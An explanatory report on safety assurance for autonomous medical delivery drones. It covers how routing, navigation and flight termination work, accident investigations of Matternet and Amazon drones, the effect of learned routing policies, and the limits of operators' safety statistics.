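# Safety assurance for autonomous drones that carry medical supplies

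## How a medical delivery drone is flown, and which parts are learned

A medical delivery drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries blood, laboratory samples, medicines, vaccines or defibrillators between health facilities, or from a depot to a patient. Most of these flights take place beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the operator cannot see the drone and relies on data from it. Safety assurance means collecting evidence about such a system and using it to argue that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For medical drones, safety has to cover both the people a falling drone could hit and the patients waiting for the cargo.

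Safety assurance has become harder since researchers began training software in simulation to choose drones' routes, because nobody writes down the rules that such software follows. How relevant the existing flight record is to such software depends on which parts of today's drones were trained.

Zipline, a Californian company that began carrying blood in Rwanda in 2016, runs the largest service. At a regional meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization in May, Zipline (2026) reported more than 2.3 million commercial deliveries, with about 3,000 more each day. *Zipline is launching healthcare drone delivery with Cleveland Clinic* (Popa, 2026) put the total at 2.5 million by July. These totals include groceries and restaurant meals as well as medical cargo, but the medical service is still large. Zipline says it serves more than 5,000 hospitals and health facilities, and in September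 *Zipline inks Côte d’Ivoire deal to expand drone delivery* (Onukwue, 2026) reported a contract to support health deliveries to a third of the Ivorian population.

Wing, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, mostly delivers shop goods to homes, but *Wing Drone Delivery* (Raju, 2026) also lists a service that carries blood samples between the rooftops of two London hospitals. Matternet makes the M2, a four-rotor drone flown by UPS Flight Forward, UPS's drone airline. UPS Flight Forward had completed more than 10,000 flights by the time the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued *Exemption No. 18339D* (2023), a permit that describes in some detail how the airline operates the M2.

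### One delivery, layer by layer

In April 2026, a woman who was nine months pregnant and bleeding heavily reached Kabgayi Hospital in southern Rwanda about three hours after she set out for help. She needed five litres of blood, and the hospital did not have her type. Two Zipline drones dropped the blood into the courtyard within minutes, according to Michigan Public's *They're a world leader in using drones for healthcare* (2026). The launch site is four miles away by road, and the trip takes half an hour by car or four minutes by air.

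An order like hers starts at the launch site, where dispatch staff take requests by phone, text message and WhatsApp, pick the stock from a warehouse and pack it. Each package must weigh at least one kilogram, because the wind could blow a lighter one off course. ITU's *How medical delivery drones are improving lives in Rwanda*, a 2019 account on the website of the UN's telecommunications agency, describes the next steps. A technician loads the box and a battery, the crew run through a checklist, and Zipline confirms the flight plan with the Rwandan aviation authority and asks for clearance.

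The routing layer sets the drone's path using a routing policy, a rule that determines where the drone goes next given its position, battery, surroundings and deliveries. A simple policy can be a list of points fixed before take-off, like the predetermined plan that Zipline's drones flew in 2019. A more complex policy recomputes the path in flight as the wind rises or the signal weakens.

The autopilot, the layer below routing, is the onboard software that stabilises the drone and flies it to the points set by the routing policy. Many times a second, it compares the drone's estimated position with the next point, calculates the tilt, heading and speed needed to reach it, and sends commands to the motors and, on a winged drone, to the control surfaces. An autopilot that is working correctly will therefore still fly the drone into a hillside if the routing policy has put the next point on the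 far side.

On the flights ITU describes, a catapult accelerates the drone to 100 kilometres per hour in half a second. The drone climbs to about 120 metres and sends its position and status over the mobile network. At the hospital it descends, opens a hatch in its belly and releases the box under a paper parachute. Back at base, a cable strung between two towers catches a hook below its tail. Zipline's newer Platform 2 aircraft flies automatically to the delivery point, lowers a tethered carrier that sets the package down, and returns to a dock to recharge, as the FAA's *Draft Environmental Assessment for Zipline International Inc. Proposed Drone Package Delivery Operations* (2025) illustrates.

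A pilot supervises all this from a control room. Wing has permission for one pilot to oversee 32 aircraft under its US air carrier certificate, by Raju's figures, and 50 in Australia. Zipline cites an approval for 100. One person can't steer that many aircraft, so the pilot's job is to notice exceptions and choose among a few responses. The M2's pilot has four commands: hold, reverse course, resume and emergency land.

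### Position, command link and operating limits

Satellite navigation (GNSS, of which GPS is the American system) finds a drone's position by timing radio signals from several satellites. The positions are typically accurate to a few metres, arrive a few times a second, and stop when something blocks or jams the signal. An inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation, updates far more often and needs no outside signal, but its small errors add up, so the position calculated from its readings drifts. Martin's *Pie From the Sky*, a post on the chipmaker Nvidia's blog, lists both among the sensors on Zipline's long-range drone.

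An autopilot combines the two. In the usual method, the Kalman filter, the software predicts the new position from the inertial readings and then shifts the prediction part of the way toward the satellite fix:

new estimate = prediction + K × (fix − prediction)

K = variance of prediction ÷ (variance of prediction + variance of fix)

If the prediction puts the drone 100 metres along its leg with a variance of 4 square metres, and the satellite fix puts it at 106 metres with a variance of 12, then K is 4/(4 + 12), or 0.25, and the new estimate is 101.5 metres. The same arithmetic can incorporate readings from air-pressure sensors, compasses and cameras. If the satellite signal disappears, the corrections stop and the uncertainty grows with every step. A false fix with a small stated variance is worse, because it pushes K toward 1 and moves the estimate toward the false position.

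The command link is the radio or mobile-network connection that carries orders to the drone and reports back from it. Because the link can fail, engineers program the drone with a lost-link procedure. UPS Flight Forward told the FAA that when a hard failure of the M2 drone's main flight computer cuts the link for longer than a set time, the drone goes to the nearest "safety zone", one of several emergency landing places along the route, and lands.

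The flight termination system is more drastic: it ends a flight at once, usually by stopping the motors and releasing a parachute. The M2's system has its own battery, so it still works after the main power fails. It activates when the onboard fault detection finds that the drone can no longer fly safely, or when the drone breaches its geofence, a virtual boundary around the route.

All these arrangements depend on the drone staying within its operating envelope, which is the range of wind, weather, places, loads and signal conditions in which the regulator has approved it to fly. Envelopes differ a good deal. UPS Flight Forward plans its M2 routes at about 275 feet (84 metres), outside controlled airspace and under visual flight rules, while Zipline reports that its US approvals allow flight in zero visibility.

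### Reinforcement learning on a map of four cells

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts a policy by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. The resulting learned policy is a routing or control rule that comes from training instead of being written by an engineer, and it is usually a neural network. AlMahamid and Grolinger (2022) define the basic terms of reinforcement learning in *Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Navigation using Reinforcement Learning*, and an invented map is enough to illustrate them.

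| B: calm air | D: clinic |
|---|---|
| **A: depot** | **C: gusts** |

The *state* is the information the policy acts on, which here is just the cell the drone occupies. An *action* is a move up, down or sideways, or staying on the ground at the depot. The *reward* is a number the designer assigns to each result, such as −1 for every move, +10 for reaching the clinic, −50 for a crash and 0 for staying at the depot. The *policy* assigns an action to each state.

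Suppose gusts bring down one drone in ten on the way out of cell C. The route through B gives a total reward of −1 − 1 + 10 = 8. The route through C gives, on average, −1 + 0.1 × (−50) + 0.9 × (−1 + 10) = 2.1. After trying both routes enough times, the algorithm learns a policy that sends the drone through B. In a realistic problem, the state also includes wind, battery charge and camera images, and a neural network replaces the short list of choices. Training usually also gives later rewards less weight by maximising the expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

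Training a real drone by trial and error leads to crashes. According to AlMahamid and Grolinger, training typically takes place in a virtual world because broken parts are expensive to replace and drones have limited computing power and batteries.

### What is learned in the fleets that fly today

Operators publish little about their code. Their publications suggest that they use machine learning in their perception software, which interprets sensor data, but give no clear sign that they use it for routing.

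Wing is the most explicit about which parts are learned. Its *Do delivery drones have cameras?* describes learned computer-vision models that label the ground at the delivery spot as road, tree or another object. Other sensors measure the distance to obstacles, and the drone shifts over slightly before delivering if a car is in the way.

Zipline has used machine learning to detect other aircraft by sound. Eight microphones on the wing of its long-range drone pick up the noise, and a mix of signal processing and machine learning locates the source, as the company's technology chief, Keenan Wyrobek, explained in Popular Science's *These drones can avoid midair collisions by listening for other aircraft*. The training data included about 15,000 planned encounters with crewed aircraft. In 2022 the system had no control over the drone. Engineers checked after each flight whether the manoeuvre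 it would have made was right, while Zipline waited for permission to switch it on. Martin later quoted the company's navigation lead on using the system to plot paths clear of other traffic. This is the closest the public record comes to describing learned routing, and only the detection is known to be learned. Recent job advertisements fit the same pattern. Zipline's *Senior or Staff MLE* is for engineers to work on onboard models that map delivery sites in three dimensions, and it mentions a separate planner team. Zipline's *Autonomy Perception CV/ML SWE* describes combining deep learning with geometric methods to spot aircraft and tall obstacles.

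Route planning varies by fleet. The M2 follows a route that UPS Flight Forward uploads beforehand and that the crew cannot alter. Raju calls Wing's planning "highly automated", and Wing's system exchanges planned flights with other operators and adjusts paths to keep drones apart. In Texas, the FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact and Record of Decision* (2025) covers up to 75 Zipline sites around Dallas and Fort Worth, with up to 400 flights a day from each. Zipline generates these routes with flight-planning software rather than by hand, and deliberately varies them so that no one place has drones overhead all the time. The pressure to automate will grow, because Zipline wants to make up to 130,000 deliveries a day in Phoenix and Tucson, according to Walsh's *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona* (2026).

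Automated route planning is not necessarily learned. Programmers have written route-finding algorithms by hand since the 1950s, and these can account for wind, noise and other traffic. Zipline's country director in Rwanda told Michigan Public that the drone has "AI software" and "can make its own decision on how to avoid the wind", but a conventional planner with a wind estimate would also fit that description. A company could be flying a trained router without announcing it, but no operator's public material shows one.

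Learned routing is still mainly a research subject, studied mostly in simulation. AlMahamid and Grolinger found 84 papers from 2016 to 2021 on reinforcement learning for drone navigation, most of them about avoiding obstacles or finding routes. The accident record, including the Matternet crashes in Switzerland, comes from drones without learned routing. It is good evidence about motors, batteries, parachutes and communication links, which a drone with a learned router would share, and it will increasingly cover learned perception as that spreads. But it provides little evidence about how a trained routing policy behaves in weather absent from its training. In *Computing on the Fly*, a report from a workshop of 47 specialists, Butler, Stewart and colleagues (2026) warn that a neural network may respect a constraint throughout training and break it in a new situation. Their example is a delivery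 fleet in a thunderstorm, with each drone's AI making its own choices. Proving that the fleet as a whole is safe would require verification techniques "that do not yet exist at scale".

### Two harms, and why they conflict

The first harm is injury to third parties, when a drone comes down on somebody or hits a helicopter. The second is a failed delivery, when the blood comes late, the sample spoils, or the package never arrives. Many engineering measures reduce both, such as a second GPS receiver that keeps the drone on course.

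Most protective rules work by interrupting the flight. Of an M2 pilot's four commands, only "resume" brings the cargo closer to its destination. Holding uses time and battery, reversing takes the cargo back, and an emergency landing leaves it away from the staff waiting for it. DroneXL's *Zipline* (2026) reports that Platform 2 aircraft deployed parachutes twice over Texas within six weeks. A parachute descent may well protect the people below, but it also ends the delivery.

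The harm from a missed delivery depends on the cargo. A clinic restocking vaccines can often wait for the next flight, but the woman at Kabgayi could not have waited. Before the drones, doctors there clamped blood vessels by hand while they waited, sometimes for hours, for blood from the capital. A drone programmed to land whenever it detects a possible problem would be very safe for the villages under its path but useless to her. However, a drone that keeps flying into too much wind and crashes in a street endangers people on the ground and also fails to deliver its cargo. Grounding the drone does not remove the risk to third parties, because the cargo then goes by road. Wing's *Our commitment to a safer way to deliver* sets the target at a lower risk to the public than conventional ground transport.

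In a learned policy, the reward sets the compromise between making the delivery and avoiding a crash. If cell B in the four-cell example is closed, the only route to the clinic goes through the gusts. Flying that route has an average reward of 2.1 and staying at the depot has a reward of 0, so the trained policy flies. If the crash penalty is raised from 50 to 100, the average reward for flying falls to −2.9, so the drone stays at the depot and the clinic gets nothing. The policy stops flying once the penalty exceeds 71. If the cargo is emergency blood and the designer scores a missed delivery at −20 instead of 0, the drone flies even with the penalty at 100, although its chance of crashing in the gusts is still one in ten.

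## What accident investigations have found

Two Matternet M2 drones crashed in Zurich in 2019. Both were part of a service that flew laboratory samples between hospitals for Swiss Post. The Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board (STSB) reconstructed both crashes almost second by second. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has examined a longer series of crashes by Amazon's MK30, a drone that delivers shopping.

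### A short circuit over Lake Zurich

On 25 January 2019, an M2 drone took off from a clinic on the western shore of Lake Zurich with blood samples for a laboratory 5.8 kilometres away. According to the summary report (*Summarischer Bericht*, in German) by the Swiss Transportation Safety Investigation Board (STSB), the drone climbed to about 60 metres, accelerated to 19 metres per second and crossed the shoreline. At 10:10:05 it lost its GPS signal but kept following the programmed route. After five seconds without GPS, the flight termination system stopped the motors and released the parachute, as it was programmed to do. The drone hit the water at about 4 metres per second and sank.

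Investigators found that the 5-volt supply to the GPS receiver and an optical landing sensor had failed. The supply ran through a connector that Matternet had modified, with pins very close together. The investigators considered a short circuit between the pins highly probable and could not exclude residual moisture inside the housing. The air over the lake was calm, hazy and just below freezing. Because the drone had only one GPS receiver on one supply, a fault in a single connector was enough to end the flight.

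The flight director, who supervised from a control room in Dübendorf, could not intervene. The on-screen warning meant that the parachute had already fired, and there was no manual trigger. The STSB had concerns about this design. If the mobile link failed, the drone would continue to its destination for up to seven or eight minutes with nobody able to intervene. If the drone entered an unusual attitude or left the approved corridor, the parachute fired without any milder response first. The board later noted that the January drone was still flying stably when it lost GPS, so a landing under power might have been possible.

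If the flight termination system's battery or control unit failed, the parachute could not open. The board calculated that the drone would then hit the ground with about 6.5 kilojoules of energy if it fell from 60 metres, or 13 kilojoules from 120 metres. These figures ignore air resistance and assume an empty drone of 11.2 kilograms (11.2 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 60 m ≈ 6,600 joules). A full load would increase the energy by almost a fifth.

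Swiss Post (2019) said afterwards that the drone's safety mechanisms had "worked flawlessly". That is fair as far as people on the ground are concerned, but the delivery failed. The drone lay 20 metres down on the lake bed until 28 January, and although the samples were intact, the investigation did not go into what the delay meant for the patients. Swiss Post and Matternet also grounded every drone, so one bad connector stopped flights for eleven weeks, until 15 April. By then Matternet had duplicated the GPS receiver, the compass and their power circuit, and had checked in test flights that a drone could continue after losing power to one receiver.

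### Two sensors that disagreed

The second crash came on 9 May 2019, 24 days after flights resumed. An M2 had carried blood samples from the University Hospital to the university's Irchel campus and took off empty for the return flight at 10:37:35. The STSB's *Final Report No. 2390*, completed in June 2023, draws on data from the memory card that investigators recovered from the wreck.

The M2's flight controller contained three inertial measurement units, or motion sensors. The software ran the Kalman filter in parallel "lanes", each using one sensor, then steered by one lane and compared it with the other. If two lanes put the drone's tilt at 5 degrees and a third puts it at 12, the software can discard the 12. If there are only two lanes and they disagree, it can detect that something is wrong but has no basis for choosing between them.

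Matternet's software, a modified version of the open-source ArduCopter from 2017, could run only two lanes, so one of the three sensors had to be excluded in advance. The default was to use sensors 1 and 2, but Matternet had configured this drone to use 1 and 3. The board thought the choice understandable because those two had agreed in test flights that January, while sensor 2 had given different values.

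At 10:38:22, with the drone moving at 12.5 metres per second, all three sensors began registering strong vibration. Two seconds later, the readings from sensor 3 diverged from the other two. The drone pitched back and forth beyond its 20-degree limit, speeding up and slowing down. At 10:38:46, the difference between the two lanes passed a threshold and the software triggered the flight termination system. Sensors 1 and 2 had continued to give similar readings, so the default pairing might not have crossed the threshold, although the vibration was already interfering with control.

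The motors stopped and the parachute came out. Its rope was looped around one of the drone's aluminium booms, and as the canopy pulled tight, a sharp edge cut the rope through. The drone fell about 100 metres into woodland. Two kindergarten teachers, out with a forest playgroup, watched it hit the ground about 50 metres away. Neither they nor the children heard the siren that was supposed to warn them. The crash injured nobody. (The recorded impact comes two seconds after the motors stopped, which does not fit the height: free fall from 100 metres takes about 4.5 seconds. Either the height or one of the times is wrong.)

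The STSB concluded that the flight director had no chance to intervene in either crash. In January, there were only five seconds in which to act. In May, the drone shook for more than twenty seconds, but the flight director's screen did not show the vibration readings. Even a prompt order to land would have relied on an autopilot that was already having trouble keeping the drone level.

Investigators never established what started the vibration. They thought the most likely cause was a bird strike or a propeller that was already damaged, and one propeller blade was missing from the crash site. They ruled out wind, because it was blowing at about 3 metres per second and the M2 was approved for winds of 8 metres per second with gusts of 12. They also ruled out overloading, because the motors were drawing less current than on the outbound flight.

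A software fix was already available. The flight controller's manufacturer had published a service bulletin on its online discussion forum in April, and from 2 May, a week before the crash, the manufacturer recommended using all three sensors in three lanes. Matternet told the board that this controller, bought in late 2018, fell outside the period the bulletin covered. The manufacturer later extended the advice to every unit. The board reasonably objected to announcing a safety-critical change on a discussion forum, since crewed aviation has dedicated channels for such notices.

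Matternet instead went back to comparing sensors 1 and 2, both of which it described as isolated against high-frequency vibration, and kept sensor 3 as a backup. By that description, there were still only two lanes. A disagreement was less likely, but if one occurred, the software still could not determine which lane was right.

### The parachute and the official response

The rope's failure is the more troubling part of the May crash, because the parachute was there to protect people when the drone failed. The Swiss regulator, the Federal Office of Civil Aviation (FOCA), acknowledged in a reply printed in the STSB's *Safety recommendation no. 553* (2019) that the attachment was a single point of failure, and that Matternet and FOCA's own design reviewers had both missed the problem. In January the parachute had held, although the jerk of its opening broke a piece out of the drone's housing.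 That one successful deployment showed that the parachute could work, but did not establish that it would work reliably.

Matternet added a second rope, removed the sharp edges and put steel sheathing where the ropes touch the chassis. It also cut the maximum ground speed from 20 to 16 metres per second, lowered the wind limit by a fifth, hired a head of safety and began automatically checking the log of every flight.

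The board issued seven recommendations to FOCA. It asked for a stronger parachute attachment, an audible siren, a gentler landing under parachute, compliance with service bulletins, a way to prevent take-off when ice or condensation could form, and propulsion that can survive a motor failure. Recommendation 589, the most relevant to routing, is that the drone attempt a controlled end to the flight before it uses the parachute.

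FOCA did not accept all of the STSB's advice. In its reply in the STSB's *Safety recommendation no. 554* (2019), it said the siren was meant to warn people beneath a drone descending by parachute, not beneath one in free fall. The board was not convinced, because whether people hear a siren depends mainly on how loud it is. Matternet fitted a continuous 100-decibel siren on its own initiative.

### Checking the board's arithmetic

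To support its call for more rotors, the STSB compared the four-rotor M2 with a six-rotor drone. It took 1,600 hours as a typical mean time between failures for one drive unit (a motor and its propeller). If any of four failures brings the drone down, and a six-rotor drone comes down only after two, then:

four rotors: 4 × 1/1,600 = 1/400 per hour

six rotors: 6/1,600 × 5/1,600 = 30/2,560,000 ≈ 1/85,333 per hour

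The second line counts every pair of failures twice, once as "motor 1 and motor 2" and again as "motor 2 and motor 1". Six motors make 15 pairs, so the figure should be about 1/170,667. The board also noted that a six-rotor drone can land with two failed motors provided they are not neighbours. Only 6 of the 15 pairs are neighbours, so the chance of a crash falls to about 1/426,667.

The corrections so far favour six rotors, but multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that losing one motor makes losing another no more likely. Ice, a bird or a shared battery can disable several at once. If one motor failure in every hundred also disabled a neighbouring motor (an invented figure), that alone would cause a crash rate of 6/1,600 × 1/100 = 1/26,667 per hour, three times the board's estimate. Six rotors are still much safer than four under any of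 these assumptions, but how much safer depends almost entirely on shared causes, which the calculation leaves out.

The other calculation concerns a landing under an intact parachute. A fully loaded M2 weighing 13.2 kilograms and descending at 5 metres per second lands with a kinetic energy of 165 joules (½ × 13.2 × 5²). The board compared this with an 80-joule limit for fatal injury and concluded that the M2 was well over the limit whatever its load. The arithmetic is correct, but it uses the top of the manufacturer's range for descent speed, which is 3 to 5 metres per second. At 3 metres per second, the same loaded drone would land with 59 joules.

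FOCA's more fundamental objection, given in the STSB's *Safety recommendation no. 587* (2023), is that the 80-joule figure comes from research on bullets and other projectiles and refers to the energy transferred to a person, whereas 165 joules is the drone's total energy. A drone that glances off a shoulder, or crumples, transfers only part of that energy. The regulator relies instead on an injury scale from car-crash research. Its approval method, SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment), initially assumes that any direct hit kills, but lets the operator argue for a lower likelihood of death with evidence about the parachute. FOCA declared the recommendation closed in September 2023.

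The regulator's account of what the 80 joules measures is more convincing. But its letter gives no transferred-energy figure for the M2, so it does not establish that a landing under parachute is harmless either. An intact parachute rope matters more than which limit is right, because a loaded M2 falling freely from 100 metres would hit the ground with about 13,000 joules, nearly eighty times as much as under its parachute.

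### Amazon's MK30

The MK30 weighs about 83 pounds (38 kilograms), almost three times as much as a loaded M2. It takes off vertically on six propellers, cruises on wings and drops packages of up to five pounds from a height of about 13 feet.

On 16 December 2024, two Amazon drones crashed at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that the first drone was coming in to land when it cut power to all six propellers at 217 feet (66 metres). Four minutes later, the second did the same at 183 feet. Each drone measured its height with lidar, which bounces laser pulses off the ground. False lidar readings led the software to register a touchdown and switch off the motors, as it would after any landing. Citing NTSB documents, Bloomberg reported that a software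 update had made the lidar more prone to false readings in rain.

Whether rain contributed to the falls is disputed. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* reports that, according to the NTSB's final report, there was no rain in the area that day. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, a copy of the record for one of the two falls, reproduces a probable cause that does not mention weather: "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". Of the two factors, only the software update is therefore well established as a cause.

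Amazon's previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath that were pushed in on landing. According to one of Bloomberg's sources, it registered a landing only if two of its three sensors, the lidar and the two prongs, agreed. Engineers removed the prongs from the MK30. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said that it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer than its predecessors, and that it was irresponsible to assume the old system would have prevented an accident. Amazon may be right about overall safety, but under a two-out-of-three rule a false lidar reading could not have stopped the motors by itself. Claims Journal adds that Amazon has since combined several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading can no longer cause a crash, which in effect restores that protection.

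The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes a February 2025 test of the "safe contingent landing", an automatic emergency landing, on Amazon's MK30 drone. The team put a cart in the delivery area and flew a second drone above the MK30 to provoke a response. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended, hitting the cart on the way down. It came to rest, then took off again without a command, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB attributed the accident to a failure to keep clear of an obstacle. Its investigators did not visit the site and relied on the operator's account. Tests are meant to find such faults, but this one occurred in a manoeuvre designed to protect the drone when something else fails.

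#### A crane, then cables

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon MK30 drones on commercial flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Amazon's ground crews checked the area for new obstacles twice a day, in the morning and around midday. That morning's check took place at about 6:58. The crane went up between 7:30 and 8:00, according to Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane*. The crane's tip was at about 197 feet, and the drones' planned route ran at about 200 feet.

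The first drone struck a crane at 9:49. The second departed at 9:56:25, more than seven minutes after the first had stopped recording data, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the board's records. It hit the same crane at 9:58, while the crane operator was still dealing with the first impact. The federal record lists no injuries, but a battery caught fire, and a police officer quoted in Newsio's *Amazon faces FAA, NTSB probe after two delivery drones crashed into crane* (2025) said one person was checked for possible smoke inhalation.

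According to the NTSB's factual account, the crane operator estimated that the drones hit at 150 to 165 feet, well below their planned height, and the recorded data do not explain why. As of August 2026, the published record of the second strike gave no probable cause. *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that Amazon paused local flights on the Thursday and planned to resume them the next day, after an internal review. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem. The timings support that view, because the loss of the first drone did not stop the second, whatever Amazon's control room knew by 9:56.

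Cables have been the recurring obstacle since then. On 18 November 2025, an MK30 clipped a cable in Waco, Texas, as it climbed away from a customer's yard. Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable* quotes Amazon's description of it as a "thin, overhead internet cable". The drone's contingent landing worked. In February 2026, another MK30 hit an apartment building in Richardson, Texas.

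On 20 November 2026, an Amazon drone delivered shampoo to a house in Huntington Woods, Michigan, and struck a fibre-optic cable on its way up. *Amazon's Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026) quotes the customer, who said the cable knocked off a propeller. The drone tried to climb, then came down on a neighbour's garage and tangled in the power lines. If the customer's account is right, the six-rotor drone did not stay in the air after losing one propeller, though the cable may well have done other damage. The FAA is investigating, and in late November the NTSB had not decided whether to join.

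### Sorting the failures

Most of these accidents happened only because more than one thing went wrong, so some appear twice in the table below. The table omits the Richardson accident because its cause is not public. It adds a case from the Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 347993* (2023), in which an operator fitted an undercharged battery to an uncrewed aircraft, which lost all power in flight.

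| Failure mode | Cases | Effect of adding a learned router |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors disagree, or one gives a false reading | Zurich, May 2019; Pendleton, December 2024 | Inherited. A false position also becomes an input to the router |
| Software change or setting | Pendleton, December 2024; Zurich, May 2019 (old software, two lanes) | Made worse, because each retraining is a software change |
| Obstacle missing from the map | Tolleson, October 2025; Waco, November 2025; Huntington Woods, November 2026 | Avoidable only if the router receives data that reveal the obstacle |
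| Loss of power or command link | Lake Zurich, January 2019; undercharged battery, 2023 | Inherited |
| Safety device fails | Parachute rope, May 2019; contingent landing, February 2025 | Inherited. The router may also change how often the device is needed |

The fourth row contains no case of a failed command link. The January drone lost its position because of a short circuit, while its mobile connection still worked. GPS interference can also make a drone lose its position. The NTSB is examining such interference as a possible factor in the fatal crash of a medical evacuation flight in New Mexico in May 2026, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026). That was a crewed aeroplane, but drones use the same signals. No investigator has named wind as the cause of any crash described here, but operators keep these drones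 on the ground in strong wind, which limits what their accidents could reveal about it.

Case reports are good evidence of how failures happen. Two organisations had judged the M2's parachute sound before an accident in May 2019 showed that it was not. Anyone assessing another drone now knows to check for sharp edges near the parachute rope.

Accident investigations are poor evidence of how often incidents happen. Swiss rules require a report only when somebody is hurt, the drone is lost or badly damaged, or a crewed aircraft is involved. The NTSB classed the Waco cable strike as a "non-action event" and did not pursue it. A drone that shakes for twenty seconds and then recovers may leave no public record. Counting crashes is also misleading because several can share a cause. The same software fault caused both falls at Pendleton, and both strikes at Tolleson involved the same crane. Calculating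 a failure rate also requires the number of flights, which comes from operating records.

### What a learned router would change

A learned route planner would depend on nearly everything that failed in Zurich. It would receive the same position estimate, send its waypoints to the same autopilot, and fly on a drone with the same parachute rope. Better training would not have helped with a short circuit.

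How a drone's flight policy is trained could affect what is underneath the drone when something breaks. The drone in the January accident fell into a lake, on a route that planners had drawn over thinly populated areas where they could. A policy trained with a penalty for flying over people might avoid them more flexibly by changing the route with the time of day, but it would need data on where people are at different times. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation (FOCA) had limited the permit for the lake route to the end of April because bathers gather on the shore in warm months. A policy trained on a map of where people live would not account for these bathers and could send drones over a crowded beach.

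The crane is a similar case. Any router that works from a map, learned or not, will miss a crane that went up half an hour after the last check. By 9:56, though, a drone had vanished on that route. A policy that took the disappearance as an input might have sent the second drone another way. A hand-written rule that halts departures whenever a drone disappears would have kept the second drone on the ground, and the rule is much easier to check. Recommendation 589 raises the same choice. A trained policy could decide where a faltering drone should land before the parachute becomes necessary, but a short list of safe landing places might work well enough.

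The accident record shows less about the risks a learned router adds, because none of the aircraft in it had one. The closest case is Pendleton, where an update changed how a sensor behaved, earlier tests had not exposed the problem, and two drones with the same software fell within four minutes. Engineers can review a change to hand-written code by reading the lines that differ, but retraining may change nearly every number in a neural network, so reviewers have to rely on testing alone before the whole fleet gets the new version.

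A router that changes course in flight could also set off the safety equipment. On the Zurich route, the flight termination system fired if the drone strayed more than 100 metres to either side of the programmed path. FOCA set the normal flight corridor at 10 metres either side, a width that more than 100 recorded flights had stayed within. If a learned policy swings 150 metres wide to avoid a gust, the system stops the motors and the drone comes down, even though the detour was meant to keep it safe. Letting the boundary move with the route would prevent this, but the boundary would then no longer protect anyone from a bad route.

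A neural network would also make crashes harder to investigate. Investigators could trace the May 2019 crash to a setting that paired sensor 1 with sensor 3, but a neural network has no such setting. They could reproduce the network's decision by running the logged inputs through the same version of the network, but only if the operator had kept both and the log had survived. In the January crash, the memory cards were damaged and the detailed record of the flight path was lost.

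## Operating records and how many flights prove a failure rate

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of flights. Delivery companies readily publish their number of flights but much less about their failures, and Zipline's headline safety claims are mainly about injuries.

### What the operators count

*Safety Facts*, a page on Zipline's website, claims more than 130 million miles "without a serious injury". The slides that Zipline presented to the International Civil Aviation Organization give 2.3 million flights with no injuries or deaths. In a press release, Zipline changed the wording to 135 million miles "without a safety incident". *Inside Zipline's Autonomous System*, a podcast page from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, claims 140 million miles and "zero incidents". But it also describes a recent flight in which a backup flight computer took over in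 mid-air and saved the delivery, which most engineers would log as an incident.

A count of injuries stays at zero when a drone crashes in an empty field or drops blood in the wrong courtyard. The two parachute descents over Texas did not change the count, and Amazon's crash in Huntington Woods would not have either, because nobody on the ground was hurt (Carmody, 2026, *Drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop; federal regulators gathering information*). That crash was still serious enough that the NTSB, as well as the FAA, is now investigating it, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans*.

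Less data is available for the other operators. A market profile of Zipline lists more than 750,000 deliveries for Wing by March 2026, but gives no count of Wing's crashes or failed deliveries. Matternet's Swiss service had made about 3,000 successful flights by January 2019, according to UAS Vision's *Swiss Post Suspends Drone Delivery Service After Second Crash*. Official records do not supply the missing figures, because reporting rules like Switzerland's do not cover late deliveries.

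Field reports describe problems more openly but cover far fewer flights. *Implementation of drone based delivery of medical supplies in North-East India* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes 80 flights in the states of Manipur and Nagaland. On some flights over dense forest and mountains, the connection was poor and the team lost tracking data, so they fitted extra radio and tracking units. Wind and drizzle forced an emergency landing on the route between Bishnupur's hospital and a health centre. Air traffic controllers suspended another operation after an attack on an army convoy, which also disrupted plans for emergency deliveries elsewhere. The researchers recorded difficulties in field diaries, but their results don't include a count of failed flights.

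| Record | Flights | What counted as a failure | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zipline, counting its own flights | 2.3 million | Injury or death | Crashes, parachute descents, failed deliveries |
| Matternet in Switzerland, investigated by the STSB | About 3,000 by January 2019 | Loss of the drone | Late deliveries, faults the drone recovered from |
| Aggarwal and colleagues, from field diaries | 80 | No definition set in advance | A total of any kind |

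Zipline compares its mileage with driving. US drivers in 2024 averaged more than 600 crashes, nearly 100 injuries and at least one death per 130 million miles. The crash figure is useful only with Zipline's own crash count. The injury figure is more impressive, but most people hurt in car crashes are inside the cars, and a delivery drone carries no people.

### The rule of three

Suppose every flight has the same chance p of failing, independently of all the others. The chance that n flights all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

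(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

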